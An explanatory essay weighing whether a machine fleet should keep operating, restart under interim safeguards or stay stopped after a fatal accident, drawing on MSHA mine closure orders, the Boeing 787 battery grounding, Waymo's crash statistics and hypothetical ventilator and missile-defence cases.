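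In November 2011, about 30 tons of rock fell from the roof of an Iowa sandstone mine onto an excavator, whose operator was unhurt in a protected cab. According to the appeals court opinion in *Pattison Sand Company, LLC v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (Murphy, 2012), the Mine Safety and Health Administration closed most of the underground mine. Within a week the agency let the company fetch equipment and send in four people, for 20 hours in total, to evaluate the ground.

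Later the company asked to send in experts to run tests, but MSHA refused because it didn't think the tests justified the danger from the unsupported roof. The refusal may have been right, but it shows that a strict stop can delay the investigation needed to lift it. The court upheld the order and, according to a later decision by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, also ruled that an independent review body could modify such orders.

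Mine law is therefore more flexible than its wording suggests, and works much like a series of hold points. It also protects only the accident site. If a machine kills a miner in Virginia, 30 CFR 50.12 doesn't stop identical machines in other mines, so it is a poor precedent for parking the other 59 trucks in a fleet of 60 after one kills someone.

### Finish the inquiry into cause, but not into blame

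Finding the cause of a death may prevent another, but deciding who was guilty usually won't. Even if a jury decides that the driver in Katy was reckless, other Teslas will still respond to a floored accelerator as his did. Deciding guilt also takes longer. Uber resumed testing nine months after the death in Tempe, while the criminal case lasted more than five years.

MSHA's order in Iowa followed this reasoning. It closed the area until an examination or investigation found that mining there was safe, whether or not anyone had decided who was at fault. According to the agency's handbook, *Accident Investigation Procedures* (2020), the objective of an investigation is to find root causes.

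The NTSB separates cause from blame too, but its rules don't require operators to wait for its findings before restarting a fleet. While the board was investigating battery failures on the Boeing 787, its chair said the FAA would decide when the aircraft could fly again, Air Cargo Next reported.

People who want the cause found before restart have to say how fully it must be understood. Investigators may know that a battery caught fire because one cell short-circuited, but not why the cell short-circuited. A sensible standard is that engineers understand the failure well enough to predict what would prevent it. The FAA reached that point with the 737 MAX within weeks of the first crash, long before the Indonesian investigators published their report.

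Blame is sometimes relevant to safety as well. An unresolved accusation that a company hid data, as Cruise did, is a good reason to delay a restart, even if the engineering looks finished. A restart doesn't have to wait for a decision on whether a supervisor should go to prison.

### Return under interim safeguards while both inquiries continue

The Boeing 787's return to service in 2013 is a good example of this approach, although it involved no autonomy and no deaths. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan when a battery of the same model failed. The FAA grounded US 787s the same day, and other countries grounded theirs.

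Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would release its contents about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that this happened twice in fewer than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000 under a Poisson model. Investigators could therefore tell that the estimate was wrong without knowing why the cells had failed.

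Boeing did not wait for the cause. It changed the battery in three ways:

- It made a cell less likely to fail, for example by reducing the range of voltages and improving checks at the factory.
- It added insulation so that one failing cell would be less likely to overheat the next.
- It put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry heat and gas outside the aircraft.

The FAA approved the changes on 19 April, after its specialists observed the tests. Its order requiring the changes took effect a week later, 100 days after the grounding.

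The investigators were still working. In September 2014 Japan's final report on the second failure reached no firm conclusion about the cause (AIN, *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown*, 2014). The NTSB finished that November and found that the failure in the Boston battery had started with a short circuit inside one of two cells, then spread to the other cells. But the board couldn't establish what had caused the short circuit, because heat had damaged the cells too badly and laboratory tests didn't resolve the question.

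By then a battery had failed with the safeguard in place. In January 2014 vapour came out of a battery in a 787 parked in Tokyo, and Boeing said the redesign appeared to have contained the problem, according to KSL's *NTSB points to battery defect in Boeing 787 fire*. This suggests that the cells could still fail and that the enclosure contained the failure, though the evidence is thin because it comes from one event and relies on Boeing's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014) reported that the NTSB also warned that cells could overheat in the redesigned battery.

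The enclosure worked without anyone having to notice a fault and react, unlike the instructions to 737 MAX pilots. A safeguard like this is harder to design for a driverless car's bad decisions.

MSHA used interim safeguards after a death in a Pennsylvania mine in December 2018. A remote-controlled conveyor system, which wasn't autonomous, crushed one of its operators, Nevin Hostetter. According to MSHA's *Fatality #10*, the agency demanded six safeguards but required only three before the machines could run again: two-way voice communication between operators, written safety checks before each shift, and a remote control that shut down after one idle minute instead of an hour. The company could add the others later, including sensors to detect people nearby or a protected compartment for the operator.

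That order of work is debatable. The safeguards required first were quick to install, but two of them depended on people following a procedure, and the strongest physical protection could be added last.

### Keep running unless the system is worse than its replacement

Defenders of this position argue that if a machine is safer than whatever would replace it, taking it away after a death will probably cause more deaths, even though nobody will be able to name the victims.

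Waymo's record is the best evidence for applying this to cars. Sataua reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers, 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The pedestrian figure counters the objection that passengers get the benefit while people on foot take the risk.

If these figures still apply, the cars have about a twentieth of the human rate of serious crashes, so a newly discovered fault would have to make them about 20 times as dangerous before human drivers were safer. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so stopping them all would put a lot of people into other cars.

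American vehicle law already tends to follow this argument, since recalls depend on finding a defect. The FAA also followed it until it grounded the 737 MAX. Waymo itself doesn't apply the argument fully, since it stopped its freeway rides nationwide although only California had ordered it to.

The weakness of the record, as Bryan Reimer pointed out, is that the software keeps changing. If the last 10 million of Waymo's 270 million driverless miles were on a new version that was no safer than human drivers, and the cars had 95% fewer serious crashes over the other 260 million, the overall reduction would still be about 91.5%, even though the cars now on the road had no safety advantage.

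A system with a good average safety record can also be dangerous in one particular setting. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still drive into closed freeway lanes. Their overall record is therefore a strong reason not to stop the whole service over the freeway fault, but it does little to justify continuing to use freeways.

Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging safety, but he says autonomous cars must be far safer than human drivers if companies want to expand. This higher standard is easier to defend for adding cars than for keeping existing ones on the road. A company that can't meet it could keep its present service but not enter new cities.

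Letting a system keep running by default during the investigation makes sense only if its record already shows that it is safer than people. A new system has no such record, and after the first death it is involved in, nobody can say whether it is safer or more dangerous than people. If it kept running, the public would bear the risk until somebody had enough evidence to stop it.

### How the positions compare

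#### Evidence lost by running

The implicated machine should stay locked away whichever position a regulator takes. Losing one machine barely affects a large fleet. The other machines hold little evidence about the death beyond what the old design was like, and investigators can preserve that by keeping a few of them or a verified copy of the software. The NTSB planned to test used batteries from other 787s, according to Air Cargo Next.

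If there is only one machine, such as the computer that controls a metro line, running it may destroy evidence that exists nowhere else. The operator then has to wait until investigators have copied what they need, which should take days or weeks, but it doesn't have to wait for their conclusions.

Keeping every machine running after a death is the hardest option to justify, because the operator may not find out that a machine was implicated until after it has overwritten its recording.

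#### Risk of a repeat

Stopping operations prevents another accident only until they resume. On 24 January 2009 a coal burst, a sudden and violent collapse of the coal face, damaged equipment at a mine run by West Ridge. MSHA issued a 103(k) order and ended it the next day. A day later, another burst hit the same part of the mine, according to a decision by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Nobody was hurt either time. MSHA issued a second order, amended it twice so that the company could move equipment, and ended it after approving a change in how the mine controlled its roof.

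That sequence is a reason to find the cause, or at least change something, before work resumes. But knowing one cause doesn't rule out another. After one fault in the Therac-25 had been identified, a second fault overdosed a patient. Interim safeguards that cover only the suspected cause are no better in this respect than an early fix. They are most useful here if they also protect against causes nobody has thought of.

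#### Missing causes and long inquiries

Waiting for the NTSB to finish would have kept the 787 grounded for almost 19 more months. The NTSB's report did not identify the missing cause, so the FAA would then have faced the same decision again. Requiring a cause before restart also puts pressure on investigators to settle for a plausible one.

The same problem arose in a smaller case in February 2018, when a doctor reported that a miner in Illinois had carbon monoxide poisoning. MSHA suspected a diesel air compressor and took it out of service for more than five weeks. It never found elevated carbon monoxide or a source for it, according to Rajkovich, Young and Althen's majority opinion for the review commission in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*.

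Long stops are expensive, but companies' estimates of their losses need checking. The sandstone company in Iowa claimed to be losing $20,000 to $50,000 a day. A government lawyer told the court that the company had shifted work elsewhere on the site and was producing at least as much as before. Equipment World's *MSHA's expansive use of Section 103(k) orders*, an article critical of the agency, complains that a mine had to stay idle for 100 days on a mere suspicion of burning underground. However, the suspicion was based on elevated carbon monoxide, and an underground fire can kill everyone in a mine.

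A rule that investigators must find the cause before a restart needs a deadline. If they haven't found it after, say, six months, the regulator should decide whether safeguards could make a restart acceptable anyway, though for some machines no safeguards will be enough.

#### The manufacturer's interest in speed

A manufacturer that can't sell or run its product will cooperate, but it will also favour whichever explanation allows the quickest fix. AECL, for example, blamed a switch it couldn't show had failed. Delaying restart until the cause is found gives the manufacturer a lot of influence if its own engineers identify it.

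Once a fleet is running under interim safeguards, the manufacturer has less reason to keep investigating. The regulator can counter this by making permission to operate expire unless the company reports progress and hands over its new data. The company has the least reason to investigate when the whole fleet keeps running without interruption, and it then holds most of the data that could show the fleet was dangerous.

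Regulators have interests too. Rajkovich and colleagues complained that MSHA had apparently finished investigating the compressor but returned it only after the company took legal action. An agency that once approved a machine may also be slow to find fault with it. MSHA's handbook addresses this by advising against investigators who come from the group that regularly inspects the mine or who are responsible for approving its plans.

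#### Services whose absence also kills

Suppose 20 patients in an intensive care unit depend on one model of ventilator, and a patient has died after one of the machines stopped. If each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally on any day, keeping all 20 running means 0.02 expected deaths a day. Switching them off without spares available would kill most of the patients within minutes.

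The hospital has to keep the ventilators running, but it can add a separate alarm and put a hand-operated breathing bag beside every bed. It can then replace the ventilators one at a time as others arrive. The machine involved in the death stays in quarantine throughout.

Whether an air defence system must stay off until the investigation is finished depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a missile battery would save 50 people in an attack, and the chance of an attack is 1% a day. Switching it off would lead to 0.5 expected deaths a day. Running it would lead to 0.002 if it had a 0.1% daily chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people on board. But if the chance of an attack fell to one in 100,000 a day, switching the battery off would lead to 0.0005 expected deaths a day, which would be safer than running it.

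A commander may have to change the decision about restarting overnight, long before any investigation ends. Having a person authorize every shot is one safeguard, but with Patriot it risked being too slow against ballistic missiles.

Most robotaxis and warehouse robots aren't in this category. Their absence is inconvenient and may shift some risk to other vehicles, but it doesn't kill people within minutes.

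### Starting the machine in order to study it

A strict ban on restoring power before the investigation ends would often be impossible to follow, because investigators may need to run the machine to finish their work. Mine investigators regularly deal with this problem.

On 21 February 2014 a remote-controlled mining machine, again not autonomous, pinned and killed Arthur Gelentser, aged 24, in a Virginia coal mine. A colleague started the machine's pump to move the boom off him, as the exception for rescue allows. MSHA closed the area by telephone about half an hour after the accident. The next day, with the closure still in force, investigators ran a series of tests on the machine and found that its controls worked properly, according to MSHA's *Final Report*.

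Investigators learned from the machine's log what the tests couldn't show, that the controls had been moving the machine for 58 seconds when it lost contact with the remote control and its pump stopped. Almost 16 minutes later, the pump ran for 18 seconds during the rescue. The machine had stayed powered in between, so investigators could rule out an intermittent starting fault the crew had noticed in the days before.

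That log survived the rescue and the tests, but the log of a machine that updates its own software might not. Investigators should therefore first make a verified copy and consider whether they could test the copy instead. MSHA's handbook advises consulting the agency's technical staff before anyone disturbs equipment that needs expert analysis. Permission for an examination start-up should also specify what the test is meant to determine, who must be present and when the power will be turned off again.

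A successful test doesn't justify a return to service. In the Illinois case, the inspector reopened the mine area and then started the suspect compressor, which didn't produce elevated carbon monoxide levels. MSHA still took it out of service the next day. Five weeks was probably too long, but the agency was right to treat testing the compressor and returning it to service as separate decisions.

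In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, a crew reactivates HAL to learn why it killed its earlier crew, then comes to depend on it for the journey home. Real operators can also drift from testing a machine to relying on it, especially if the test goes well and they are short of machines. Someone other than the investigator should therefore decide whether the machine returns to work.

### When each position is strongest

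| Position | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Finish every investigation first | The site or machine is the only source of the evidence; normal work would destroy it; the operator has already hidden or destroyed evidence; a safe replacement is available |
| Finish the inquiry into cause, but not into blame | Engineers can probably reproduce the failure within months; no safeguard would work without knowing the cause; nobody credibly accuses the company of hiding data |
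| Return under interim safeguards | A safeguard limits the harm whatever the cause; it doesn't rely on someone reacting in seconds; the cause may never be found; the permission expires unless the regulator renews it |
| Keep running unless the system is worse than its replacement | Stopping would soon kill more people than continuing; or the current version has a long, good record in the same conditions. In both cases, investigators have secured the implicated machine, and no narrower restriction would remove the danger |
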